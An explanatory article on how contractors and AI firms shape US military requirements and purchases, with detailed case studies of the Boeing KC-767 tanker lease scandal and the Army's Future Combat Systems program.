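# How defense contractors and AI companies influence what militaries decide to buy

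## How a military decides what it needs, and where sellers come in

Military procurement is how a government obtains weapons, equipment, software and services for its armed forces. Private companies make most of what modern militaries buy. They also tell officials what is technically possible, comment on draft specifications, lobby legislators for funding, hire former officers and supply much of the evidence that a product works. A seller can therefore affect a purchase long before anyone asks for bids. Auditors, courts and legislatures have spent decades examining how far that influence reaches and whether it leaves the military better or worse equipped.

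The United States has the largest military budget in the world and the fullest public record of these dealings. Its Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has about $1 trillion to spend in fiscal year 2026, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War, a secondary name under an executive order, according to *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper from the Congressional Research Service. American officials usually call the process "acquisition". *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2014) used that term for the whole life of a system, from design and engineering through testing and deployment to disposal.

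### From a gap to a fielded system

A purchase normally starts with a gap, something that forces need to do but cannot do well enough, such as seeing what lies behind the next ridge. Military staff turn the gap into a *requirement*, an official statement of the needed capability, which officials later use to choose and test products. A requirement can be broad ("observe vehicles five kilometers away at night") or narrow ("a drone with a thermal camera and an hour's endurance"). The narrower it is, the less choice officials have later. *JCIDS Rewired* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, argues that if you change the requirements process, "you change the entire defense marketplace."

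For decades that process was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services wrote long justifications for new programs, which went through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council was at the top. Its members are the vice chiefs of the services, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff leads it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). Critics thought the system was too slow and too rigid. When Congress ordered a review of JCIDS, industry representatives sat on the review team alongside military officers, officials, academics and think-tank researchers, according to RAND's *Modernizing the Department of Defense Requirements Process*. The team found a clear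 consensus that the system needed modernizing.

In August 2025 the Pentagon began to abolish its joint process for approving requirements. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the order, which also exists in a version dated November 7, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Under the order, each service decides its own requirements. The joint council stops approving them, as far as the law permits, and instead ranks the forces' shared "Key Operational Problems" each year. A requirement now counts as joint only if the vice chairman signs a memo that cites a legal basis for it, and the Joint Staff then has 15 days to rule on it.

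Two new bodies connect the ranked problems to money and companies. The Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, under the vice chairman and the deputy secretary, takes up the most pressing problems in each budget cycle and recommends funding for solutions. In exceptional cases, it can also single out a service's own requirement for change or cancellation. The Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, under the Pentagon's research chief, describes the problems to industry, runs experiments with companies' products and recommends to the board which solutions to fund. Congress also significantly modified the joint council and created portfolio acquisition executives in the 2026 defense authorization act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FY 2026 NDAA*. These executives run groups of related programs and can trade one requirement against another.

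Once a requirement exists, officials are supposed to consider different ways to meet it. An *analysis of alternatives* is a study that compares those options before one is chosen. For the ridge, they might include a drone, a sensor on a mast, satellite pictures or more scouts. The service that wants the system usually conducts the study, and the Pentagon's office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation guides and reviews it. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the plan behind the November 2025 overhaul, called these studies "redundant and excessive" and proposed replacing them with experiments and demonstrations of existing or emerging technology. It left the details to a later proposal. A demonstration takes less time than a study and may reveal more about whether a machine works. But it can compare only the options that someone brings to it, and companies have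 no reason to demonstrate an option they can't sell, such as more scouts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) explains that civilian and military leaders decide which programs to fund through an annual cycle called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. Congress then makes the final decision through a defense authorization act and a separate appropriations act. A system that survives this stage may become a *program of record*, with its own line in the multi-year defense budget. Companies prize that status because they can expect years of income from it. Many prototypes never reach it, and officials call the gap between a working prototype and steady funding the "valley of death". The Office of the Secretary of War created a Joint Acceleration Reserve, starting with the 2027 budget, to help promising systems get through this gap. Lawmakers have supported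 faster buying, but with reservations. In a January 2026 report on the defense spending bill, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*, they warned that speed "must be factored alongside cost, performance, lethality, and scalability."

Program managers and contracting officers choose the supplier, usually through a competition. A *sole-source award* is a contract given to one company without competition, which US rules allow only for stated reasons, such as urgency or a lack of other firms that can meet the requirement. An *other transaction agreement* is a US contract form, used mostly for prototypes, that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. It attracts firms unwilling to do the normal paperwork, and a successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a second competition. The Department of War strategy directs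 officials to use these agreements for prototypes and follow-on production wherever that serves soldiers and taxpayers. One expert quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* thought they were also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Both outcomes are possible, and much depends on how openly officials choose the firm that builds the prototype.

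Next, engineers test whether the system meets its specification. Ordinary military users then try it in realistic conditions, which is called *operational testing*. The services run the trials, and a Pentagon test office oversees those of the most important programs. The last step is fielding, which means issuing the system to units along with training, spare parts and support.

Since 2020 the Pentagon has had six acquisition pathways, one of them for software (Lugo and Davis 2026, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*). After a planning phase, a software program repeats a cycle of planning, coding, building and testing instead of moving through the steps above in sequence, and new versions are released whenever they are ready. Testing and fielding therefore overlap, and the supplier stays involved after the software is first fielded.

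### The openings for a seller

A company can act at every one of these steps, mostly by legal and ordinary means.

| Step | What a seller can do | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the requirement | Meet officials during market research, comment on or draft specifications, sit on advisory boards | The features that every later bidder must offer |
| Comparing alternatives | Supply cost and performance figures, stage demonstrations | Which kinds of solution officials consider at all |
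| Budgeting | Lobby members of Congress and their staff, donate to campaigns | Whether the money exists, and for how long |
| Choosing a supplier | Bid, offer a cheap prototype, challenge a lost award | Who competes, and under which contract form |
| Testing | Provide test data, send engineers, certify its own product | The evidence that the system works |
| Fielding | Update the software, train users, hold the data | How much it would cost to change supplier |

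Hiring plays a part in every row of the table. People move in both directions between government posts and the companies those posts deal with, a pattern known as the *revolving door*. A company that employs a retired program manager learns how the office makes decisions. A government that recruits an executive gains someone who knows the industry and may still have friends, habits or investments there. Feinberg, who signed the order on requirements and helps lead the new board, cofounded and formerly ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Such a past does not show that any decision was wrong. Ethics rules deal with it mainly by having officials sell investments and through *recusal*, which means withdrawing from decisions that affect their own financial interests.

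Newer technology companies still spend far less on politics than the five largest defense contractors, but they are catching up in how much attention they give it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI companies with Pentagon ties and found that their spending on defense lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The nine had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. It is impossible to tell from these figures which decisions, if any, would have been different without the lobbying.

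### Information and influence

Some of this contact is useful. Officials who write requirements without talking to industry may ask for something that is physically impossible or that factories cannot make, or may overlook a product that already exists. Sellers know what things cost, how quickly a plant can expand and which components are about to become obsolete. The government also knows less than it once did. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), government planners in World War II dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced technology development and lost much of its own ability to build weapons, maintain them and manage their purchase. Toh and Mullins consider the resulting dependence dangerous, but accept that buying commercial technology can save money and bring in private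 innovation.

Sellers inform a military when they make claims that officials can check and that remain useful even if a rival wins the contract. They influence it when they affect the decision by other means, such as access, gratitude, the prospect of a job or control over which options are considered. The two often happen together. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in a 2020 book of watching service members juggle a dozen chat windows and copy information by hand from one machine to another. This is information, since anyone who visits a command post can confirm it. But Brose is also the chief strategy officer of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons systems, and his employer becomes relevant when the argument moves from "this is slow" to "buy networked, automated systems".

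In a hypothetical case, an officer is writing a specification for a small drone that soldiers will carry on foot. At a market research meeting, an engineer from one company explains that its drone weighs 1.9 kilograms and that soldiers like it. The officer needs a weight limit and writes "no more than 2 kilograms". The two competing drones weigh 2.3 and 2.6 kilograms, and one of them stays in the air twenty minutes longer. Nobody has lied or taken a bribe, but only one product now meets the requirement, so the contracting officer may even have lawful grounds for a sole-source award. Whether anything went wrong depends on where the number came from. If a study of soldiers' loads had already put the limit at 2 kilograms, the seller merely had the right product. If the number came from the company, the seller in effect wrote the requirement. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, so an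 auditor would have to ask what the military would lose by allowing 2.4 kilograms.

### Whether to buy, and whether it works

The example involves two decisions that are easy to confuse. A *necessity judgment* is the decision that a military needs a capability and that buying this kind of product is the right way to get it. A *safety judgment* is the decision that a system works reliably enough, and within the law, to be used. Toh and Ayoub make a similar distinction when they ask the military to assess a new technology's proper role in filling gaps, and then to test whether it is safe, effective and compatible with fundamental rights.

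Service staffs, the joint boards, budget officials and Congress decide whether a product is necessary, while testers, engineers, military lawyers and commanders decide whether it is safe. A drone may pass every trial even though scouts would have done the job better, and a product built for a real need may fail. A company has an obvious stake in its product being judged necessary, but officials can also consult its competitors and their own troops. On safety, the company may be the only party that has the relevant data.

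The judgment of what the military needs and the judgment of whether a product works are not fully independent, because testers measure a system against its requirement. In the invented case, they would weigh the drone, find it under 2 kilograms and record a pass. Nothing in their instructions would lead them to notice that the weight limit had shortened its flight by twenty minutes. Buying by demonstration links the two judgments more closely. Under the Department of War strategy, companies will propose and demonstrate answers to operational problems, and a successful demonstration can qualify a product for contracts to develop, produce and field it. The same demonstration, built around the seller's own equipment, then serves as evidence both that the military should want such a product and that it works. The Office of the Secretary of War does require its own experiments with industry to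 comply with procurement law and federal ethics rules.

### Why AI widens the opening

For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Toh and Ayoub caution that this figure covers remotely operated drones as well as AI, and leaves out AI in many other places. The sum is small relative to the whole budget, but the kind of product it buys creates difficulty.

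A truck that passes its tests in March will perform much the same in September, but a machine-learning model, which learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules, may not. Lugo and Davis describe how such models can "drift", meaning that their performance degrades as the environment, the mission or the incoming data changes. The remedy is to monitor, retrain and retest the model. If the supplier does the retraining, it also decides what the military owns with each new version, and the original safety judgment applies to less and less of the model.

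Often the military does not own the AI it uses. Toh and Mullins write that the armed forces are largely renting commercial AI, which limits their ability to oversee the models, algorithms and flows of data behind life-and-death decisions. Toh and Ayoub likewise question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems. (Amos Toh co-wrote both pieces, so they are not independent sources.) A company that holds the code, the labeled data and the connections to other systems can also make it very expensive to switch suppliers. Dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much or take too long is called *vendor lock-in*. The supplier may not fully know its own product either, since many products rest on models and datasets from other firms, and flaws or deliberate backdoors in that material can pass into a fielded system.

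An AI system's behavior can vary with its inputs, its surroundings and the computer chips it runs on, so nobody can test every case. A buyer may be unable to recreate the conditions that matter most, such as a front line full of electronic jamming. A company whose product has already been used in those conditions has records that the buyer lacks, and can choose which to show. Sellers can misjudge those conditions too. Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine were error-prone, hard to repair and easy to foil with fairly basic jamming, according to Toh and Ayoub.

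Better rules could close part of this gap. To see how much of it existing rules already close, Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software pathway. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, used as a control, was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. At each stage, they asked whether Pentagon policy gave the program office explicit, partial or no usable direction on data, testing, security, upkeep and human oversight.

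The policies covered general cybersecurity and modular software reasonably well. They gave weak guidance or none on governing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain and managing drift. On data rights, for example, an office would find guidance on protecting its data and negotiating for access, but no standard for label quality and no description of the data a contractor must hand over so that someone else could retrain the model later. Supplementary guidance on AI fills some of these gaps, but it is in separate documents that program offices must find and interpret themselves.

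The study is based on an interpretation of policy for imaginary programs, so it cannot show how real offices behave. It does identify the questions an office must answer with little help, and the contractor's own engineers will often be best placed to offer answers.

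## The Boeing tanker lease, 2001–2005

In 2001 the US Air Force relied mainly on the KC-135, a 1950s jet related to the Boeing 707 airliner, to refuel its other aircraft in flight. Over the next three years it tried to lease 100 replacement tankers from Boeing without a competition. Officials had matched the requirement to a tanker that Boeing was building for Italy. Congress cancelled the lease, and two people went to prison. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, reviewed the deal three times between 2003 and 2005 and documented in detail how officials developed the requirement.

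### From a distant need to a lease

At the start of 2001, the Air Force planned to begin replacing its KC-135 tankers in 2013. Its experts had just finished a study with Boeing and Rockwell, another aerospace company, and estimated that the planes could remain useful up to 2040. They judged the structure strong and the corrosion manageable, and expected upkeep costs to grow by about $20 million a year. According to *The Iron Triangle Manifested* (Punjani, 2012), a National Defense University case study, Boeing offered to sell the Air Force 36 tankers derived from its 767 airliner in the same month the KC-135 study came out. Boeing did not yet have such a tanker and began work on one after Italy signed a contract that July. The Air Force lacked the money and did not pursue the offer.

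The attacks of September 11 raised the average flying time of a KC-135 from 308 hours a year to 435. The Air Force now wanted tankers sooner, but it had already committed its procurement money to fighters and transport aircraft. The attacks also reduced demand for airliners. Boeing announced 30,000 layoffs and needed orders to keep the 767 production line open.

Punjani found conflicting accounts of who first suggested a lease. In one, Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, a senior member of the Appropriations Committee, asked the Air Force for a creative way to fund new Boeing aircraft. In another, Boeing officials discussed a lease on September 25, 2001, with Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's second-ranking acquisition official. According to Boeing's meeting notes, Druyun would free up money by cutting back modernization of the existing tankers. She also asked Boeing to help prepare the presentation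 she would take to Stevens.

In November Boeing hosted a fundraiser for Stevens in Seattle and contributed $21,900 to his campaign. A month later Stevens put a lease provision into the defense spending bill. The provision became law in January 2002 as Section 8159 of the appropriations act. It authorized the Air Force to lease up to 100 Boeing 767s for no more than ten years each, but not to buy them. The present value of the total payments could not exceed 90 percent of what the aircraft were worth. The committees that normally authorize programs before other committees fund them had not approved the plan. Senator John McCain, a member of one of those committees, became the plan's most persistent opponent.

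A lease got around the budget problem. A service buying an aircraft normally needs the full price in procurement funds at the outset. Under an operating lease, in which the user returns the aircraft at the end, the service could pay year by year out of operating funds.

EADS, the European parent of Airbus, asked for a chance to compete. In February 2002 the Air Force requested information from Boeing and EADS and gave them two weeks to respond. At the end of March it judged the EADS aircraft "higher risk" because the company had no working boom, the rigid pipe through which Air Force tankers pass fuel to other aircraft. By April the Air Force was working on a lease with Boeing alone.

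### Fitting the requirement to the 767

The Air Force set out its users' needs in a mission need statement completed in November 2001. Its staff then had to turn those needs into an operational requirements document, the detailed list against which a tanker would be designed. While Congress was still considering the lease, a deputy director on the Air Force staff told the drafters that requirements for the first 100 aircraft should correspond closely to the Italian 767 tanker. The official also told them to leave out anything that would lengthen the delivery schedule and substantially raise costs, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Boeing KC-767A Tanker Aircraft* (2004).

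The drafters kept everything users had asked for but divided the list into three stages, called spirals, and applied only the first to the first 100 aircraft. Staged development is normal, since forces get something useful early and improve it later. But the Air Force had no plans to give these 100 aircraft 29 of the 65 capabilities in the later stages (12 of the 48 in the second and all 17 in the third). It would get those 29 only if it bought a different tanker. The deputy director acknowledged that the aircraft with all the second- and third-stage features might not be the 767.

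Some needs that did not belong to the later stages also dropped out when officials negotiated the contract and wrote the technical specifications.

| What users had asked for | What the Air Force had arranged for the first 100 aircraft |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information with other forces' systems, one of seven parameters considered most essential | Missing from the contract, which covered the other six |
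| Refueling several aircraft at once | Missing from the contract |
| Carrying cargo and passengers together, and evacuating the wounded | Missing from the specifications |
| Ability to perform every assigned mission at least 80 percent of the time | Missing from the specifications |
| A service life of 40 years at 750 flying hours a year | A design derived from the Italian tanker, which had a 20-year life, and no agreed measure for checking the longer one |
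| Secure communications and combat identification | Missing from the specifications |

Corrosion was a main argument for replacing the old tankers early, yet the specification for the new ones included no measures to prevent it. The Air Force agreed to add them. It also agreed to address the missing communications requirements, but through changes made after signing the contract, which the auditors warned could be costly. It defended the decision to defer other capabilities, arguing that no airplane suits every refueling mission and that a fleet can mix types with different strengths. The auditors accepted that tankers need not be identical, but still thought the first 100 had to be upgraded to meet essential needs. The Air Force had at least required the new aircraft to refuel better than the oldest KC-135s they would replace.

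On June 7, 2002, members of the Joint Requirements Board, which reviewed the document on behalf of all the services, asked the Air Force briefer whether it had been tailored to the 767. The briefer said no, and the board approved the document, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Pentagon report indicates Boeing investigation widening*, which relied on officials familiar with the 2004 audit. The board also had the drafters remove passages specific to the 767, which made the document look more neutral but left in place the decision to match the Italian aircraft.

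The Air Force never did an analysis of alternatives, which might have exposed the problem. The Pentagon's Leasing Review Panel compared leasing the 767 only with buying it, not with refurbishing the KC-135s, choosing an Airbus or waiting. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Leasing Actions* (2003) suggested that the Air Force should at least have weighed the need for a formal analysis, and that it lease only enough aircraft to cover immediate concerns until it had money to buy more.

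### The price and the testing plan

Companies that receive large contracts without competition must normally give the government their cost data. The law exempts commercial items, on the theory that sales on the open market have already shown whether the price is reasonable. The Air Force contracting officer classified the tanker as a commercial item because a converted 767 would "still be an airplane, with a hull, wings, tail, engines, and avionics." The auditors replied that the tanker had no commercial market. Without Boeing's cost data, the negotiators relied on Boeing's own estimates, a discounted price found on the Internet and figures from the Italian program.

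The Leasing Review Panel obtained an outside analysis from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, which brought the price down from $150 million per aircraft to $131 million. The Pentagon approved the lease at that price in May 2003. The institute's final estimate, in July, was $120.7 million, according to Punjani. The difference comes to about $1 billion over 100 aircraft.

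Lease payments could not exceed 90 percent of an aircraft's value, so the Air Force had a reason to want the aircraft valued highly. With each aircraft valued at $131 million, the payments came to 93 percent. When the Air Force counted the interest on Boeing's construction financing as part of the value, the value rose to $138 million and the payments fell to 89.9 percent. At ordinary commercial rates, a six-year lease would have cost between 35 and 57 percent of an aircraft's value.

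Boeing would have sold the tankers to a trust created for the deal, which would borrow the money from investors and lease the aircraft to the Air Force for six years. The Air Force would then have to return them or ask Congress for permission to buy them at about $44 million each. In a 2003 review, the Inspector General pointed out that it would be wasteful to pay 90 percent of the price of an aircraft that could last 40 years and return it after six. Congress shared some of these doubts, and in November 2003 it limited the lease to 20 aircraft and allowed the Air Force to buy the other 80.

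The Air Force planned to sign for all 100 tankers more than three years before its operational tests. US law requires realistic operational and survivability testing before a major weapons program moves beyond a small first batch. In January 2004, officials in the Pentagon's test office wrote that buying 80 aircraft meant going past the first batch, so the tests had to come first. Air Force testers hoped to learn something earlier by flying the Italian version, but it had a different rudder, cockpit, flaps and fuel tanks. The Air Force said it intended to comply with the testing laws, but the auditors doubted this because it had no plans to revise its strategy.

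The *Los Angeles Times* article "Pentagon Watchdog Questions Boeing Deal" reported that the problems could have cost the government up to $4.5 billion more than necessary on a $23.5 billion deal. The Inspector General's 2005 report described the lease as an attempt at a program that "did not satisfy requirements and was not cost effective", according to "US: Pentagon, Air Force Officials Criticized for Boeing Tanker Deal", a news report on CorpWatch.

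### The campaign around the lease

Boeing's lobbyists concentrated on the appropriations committees in both chambers. Supporters there included Senator Patty Murray and Representative Norm Dicks of Washington State, where Boeing assembled the 767. Dicks said that the Air Force would buy tankers from Airbus only over his dead body. For these members the lease also meant jobs at home, an ordinary concern for legislators but one unrelated to whether the military needed the aircraft.

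Readers did not know that some of the people who argued publicly for the lease had ties to Boeing. In August 2003 Richard Perle, an adviser to the Pentagon, and a co-author praised the lease in the Wall Street Journal. They did not mention that 16 months earlier Boeing had committed $20 million to an investment firm in which Perle was a principal. Boeing had briefed Perle on the tankers a month before the article appeared but denied any part in writing it, according to the Everett Herald's *Adviser's Boeing tie not disclosed*. A retired admiral also argued for the lease in the trade newspaper Defense News, and his ties to Boeing came to light only later. The arguments could still have been right, but readers took them for the views of independent experts and so had no reason to discount them.

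A few officials inside the government objected. On June 20, 2003, Ken Krieg, who headed the Pentagon office that evaluated programs and their costs, sent senior officials a memo stating that the lease made no economic sense and violated contracting regulations. Senior officials who backed the lease responded with angry e-mails, and some tried to suppress damaging information, according to Government Executive's *The Plane Truth* (2005). The public learned of the e-mails because McCain and the Inspector General obtained and released them. But the first public version of the 2005 report hid Boeing's e-mails and several references to Boeing out of deference to the company's privacy, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Less Secretive Boeing Tanker Report Revives Questions*.

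### Suspension and cancellation

In November 2003 Boeing fired Druyun, who had joined the company that January, and Michael Sears, its chief financial officer, for discussing a job for her at Boeing while she was still handling the company's business for the Air Force. The firings led the deputy secretary of defense to put the lease on hold on December 1 and ask the Inspector General whether there was any compelling reason not to proceed.

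The auditors' March 2004 report was more restrained than later criticism suggests. The auditors found no compelling reason to abandon the tankers, but said the Air Force had not met five legal provisions covering commercial items, testing, contract pricing and leasing. They advised the Pentagon not to go ahead until it had fixed these problems. Because time was short, they did not examine the condition of the fleet, whether the tanker requirement was valid, or whether other aircraft might work. They therefore showed that officials had fitted the requirements document to the 767, but not that the 767 was the wrong aircraft.

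In October 2004 Congress ended the lease and directed the Air Force to buy tankers through its normal purchasing process. Air Force Secretary James Roche and acquisition chief Marvin Sambur resigned the next month. Investigators in the 2005 inquiry into who was responsible interviewed 88 people from the Pentagon and the Air Force, but nobody from Boeing, Congress or the White House. They could therefore explain how officials broke the rules, but could say much less about where the pressure to break them came from.

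### The case for the lease

The Air Force had a real argument for the lease. Its KC-135s were old and flying more than planned. In March 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that corrosion was costing more than predicted and that regional commanders ranked new tankers among their highest priorities. The Air Force also expected a lease to deliver sooner, with the first tanker arriving in August 2006 rather than in fiscal year 2009 under its plan for an ordinary purchase. By the time funding for a replacement program began, the lease would have supplied more than 70 new tankers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Tanker Blame Game*.

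The evidence that the tankers needed replacing urgently was weaker. In *Oral Testimony of the Honorable Joseph E. Schmitz* (2005), Schmitz, the Inspector General, told the Senate that the Air Force had neither identified nor funded an urgent need to replace its tankers before September 11 or immediately after it. In May 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, also called the corrosion manageable and saw no compelling reason to acquire 100 tankers at once. According to the Associated Press' *767 fuel tanker deal takes another hit* (2004), the board found that officials could postpone the spending if they accepted higher maintenance costs. Commanders could reasonably have preferred to pay for new aircraft, but nobody had laid out the costs of both options before the Air Force committed itself to the 767.

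Sambur's office maintained that Congress had mandated the purchase and that the Air Force had followed the rules. Section 8159 authorized a lease of "not more than" 100 aircraft but did not require one, so the auditors thought the Air Force still had to decide whether and how fully to use that authority. Schmitz testified that officials had acted as if the provision waived legal requirements that it had not waived. Congress had made it easy to skip the usual steps, though, because by naming the 767 it had in effect already made the choice that an analysis of alternatives is meant to inform.

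The Air Force also explained the lack of an analysis by noting that only Boeing offered a boom-equipped tanker at the time. That is a good reason to prefer Boeing to Airbus, but not to reject refurbishment or a smaller order. Boeing said its design met every Air Force requirement, which would be expected given how the Air Force had written them.

### Druyun and the law on personal conflicts

Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids executive branch employees to participate personally and substantially in matters that affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating about a job. Officials may look for work in industry, but must first withdraw from matters affecting the prospective employer. Druyun met Sears in October 2002 to discuss a job at Boeing while still negotiating the tanker lease for the Air Force, and did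 not recuse herself until November. Boeing already employed her daughter, but Section 208 does not cover the interests of an adult child.

Druyun pleaded guilty to a felony in April 2004 and served nine months in prison. Sears pleaded guilty that November and was sentenced to four months. Druyun said in court papers that the tanker deal was a "parting gift" to Boeing, according to Project On Government Oversight's *New Emails Refuel the Air Force Tanker Scandal*. She admitted agreeing to a higher price than she thought appropriate and giving Boeing what she believed was a rival's confidential pricing data.

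Another law, the Procurement Integrity Act, prohibits officials from disclosing bidders' confidential information or the government's evaluations before it awards a contract. An official who works on a competitive purchase and hears from a bidder about a job must report the contact, then turn the job down or withdraw from the purchase. These rules apply to competitions, so they largely do not cover a sole-source deal like the tanker lease. Another rule, which does cover sole-source contracts, bars officials who held key roles on a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year. They may still work for a division that does not make similar products, and Druyun went to Boeing's missile defense business.

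Section 207 of the criminal code restricts what officials can do after they leave government. They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific contract in which they took a substantial personal part. For matters that were only under their responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not seek official action from their old department for one year. These limits all concern contact with the government, so a former official can generally still advise an employer behind the scenes, and that advice may help the company more than direct contact would.

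Congress tightened the rules after the scandal. Since 2008, senior Pentagon officials and certain acquisition staff who worked on purchases above $10 million have had to get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a defense contractor within two years of leaving. Contractors may not knowingly pay them without one. In 2017 Congress also barred retired generals, admirals and their civilian equivalents from lobbying the Pentagon for one or two years, depending on rank.

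The older statutes still set the basic limits in 2026. Presidents have sometimes also required their appointees to sign ethics pledges, but President Trump revoked the Biden administration's pledge in January 2025, before many of the officials with industry ties started at the Pentagon. Separate contracting rules cover the conflicts of interest of companies rather than individuals.

The convictions explain only part of the tanker deal. Druyun's hopes of a job may have raised the price, but they do not account for the requirement. Her job talks began about nine months after Section 8159 became law, and an Air Force official had told the requirement's drafters to follow the Italian aircraft even earlier. The Pentagon also approved the lease six months after she recused herself. Stricter rules on job talks might have removed her from the negotiations sooner, but they would not have made the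 Air Force carry out an analysis of alternatives.

### The same purchase, with a competition

The Air Force started again with an analysis of alternatives, which the research organization RAND completed in March 2006. In January 2007 the Air Force invited bids for a new program, the KC-X, under which it could buy up to 179 tankers. The Department of Defense Inspector General checked the program against its earlier findings and concluded, in *Air Force KC-X Aerial Refueling Tanker Aircraft Program* (2007), that the Air Force had set its requirements properly and opened the purchase to competition. The Inspector General was still concerned about price because the competition covered only 80 of the aircraft. The Air Force intended to buy the other 99 from the winner without a new contest, and its plan did not require that company to supply cost data.

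In 2008 Northrop Grumman won the tanker contract with an aircraft based on an Airbus. Boeing protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputed contract awards for Congress. The GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the Air Force reopen the bidding, but stressed that it had not judged which aircraft was better. According to *Travail of the Tanker* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO officials also suggested that the Air Force may have stated its requirements poorly. A losing company can use a protest to delay a rival, but this one also exposed errors in the Air Force's evaluation.

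Boeing won the next competition in February 2011 with the KC-46A, another tanker derived from the 767. Deliveries were due to begin in August 2017 but began in January 2019, and by October 2020 the Air Force had 38 of the 179 planned aircraft. Much of the trouble was with the refueling boom, a component whose absence had counted against Airbus in 2002. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2021), Boeing changed the boom's design significantly, and Air Force program officials did not ensure that the critical technologies had been demonstrated in a relevant test environment.

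## The Army's Future Combat Systems, 2003–2009

Future Combat Systems was the largest purchase the US Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to replace most of its combat vehicles with a family of lighter machines joined by a wireless network. In May 2003, it hired Boeing to manage the program's development. That made Boeing partly a supplier and partly a member of the Army's management. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in April 2009, after the program had cost about $14 billion.

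### A brigade built around software

The number of systems changed several times, but after 2007 there were 14. They included eight kinds of armored vehicle, as well as drones, ground robots, a missile launcher and sensors that soldiers would leave in place. The Army planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of its active force.

An Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tons, much of it armor that lets the crew survive a hit. The Future Combat Systems vehicles were meant to weigh less than half as much, so that aircraft could carry them to a war quickly. Their crews would rely on the network to find the enemy and shoot first. Software would control about 95 percent of the systems' functions, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs.

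The idea for Future Combat Systems came from the Army, whose planners had developed it in war games since the late 1990s. In 2010 the Army asked RAND to study what went wrong. According to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), the games were meant to raise questions about the concept, but the Army came to treat them as evidence that it would work. The Army also wrote detailed requirements before carrying out the standard assessments of what its forces lacked. The weakest part of the case that the Army needed the program was therefore the Army's own work.

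### Why the Army hired an integrator

A *lead systems integrator* is a contractor that manages the development of many systems for the government and makes them work together. Boeing took the job with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a technology services company, as its subcontractor.

The Army said it could not do the job itself, and a June 2007 GAO report described three reasons. The infantry, armor, artillery and aviation branches were used to developing equipment separately and had a poor record of making it work together. The Army knew a lot about tanks but had too few people skilled in software and networks. It also lacked the staff to run a separate office for each system, partly because the Pentagon's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002. Filling the gap would have taken one to two years, according to RAND, and the first milestone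 was 16 months away.

Army leaders also believed that contractors have less reason to take care over development because they usually make most of their profit in production. They thought a company paid well for development, with no promise of production work, might do it better. The Army also hoped to break up the fixed groups of suppliers that large contractors normally bring with them.

The GAO thought the Army had been candid about its limits. But the Army had also chosen the schedule that made an integrator seem necessary. That schedule allowed about five and a half years to develop everything at once, less than a single weapon system typically takes.

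### What Boeing did that a prime contractor does not

Boeing helped refine the requirements it was hired to meet, whereas a prime contractor ordinarily builds to requirements set by the government. The Army wrote the operational requirements for the whole brigade, then Boeing, its subcontractors and Army officials turned them into requirements for each vehicle, drone and sensor. If the Army had been buying a single system, it would have set those requirements itself. The Pentagon objected that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had confused operational requirements with the design specifications that any contractor derives from them. The GAO changed its description of Boeing's role from "definition" to "refinement" of requirements but still considered the role unusual.

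The Army wanted the vehicles to be light enough for its C-130 transport aircraft, but at 24 tons they could not carry enough armor. After studying the problem with Boeing, the Army raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. It did so partly because a lightweight armor it was developing separately had not performed as hoped. The decision was reasonable and was the Army's to make, but Boeing, which advised on how far to relax the requirement, was earning fees for as long as development continued.

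Boeing also ran competitions for the next tier of suppliers. Army officials took part in the selections and could veto them, which gave the Army far more say than usual. It even helped choose a fourth-tier subcontractor, for a system to protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades, and it could insist that different vehicles use the same engines and sensors. In June 2009 testimony, the GAO recommended keeping this kind of visibility into suppliers in later programs. The drawback was that losing bidders could not protest to the GAO the way Boeing did over a tanker award in 2008, because the contracts were between private companies.

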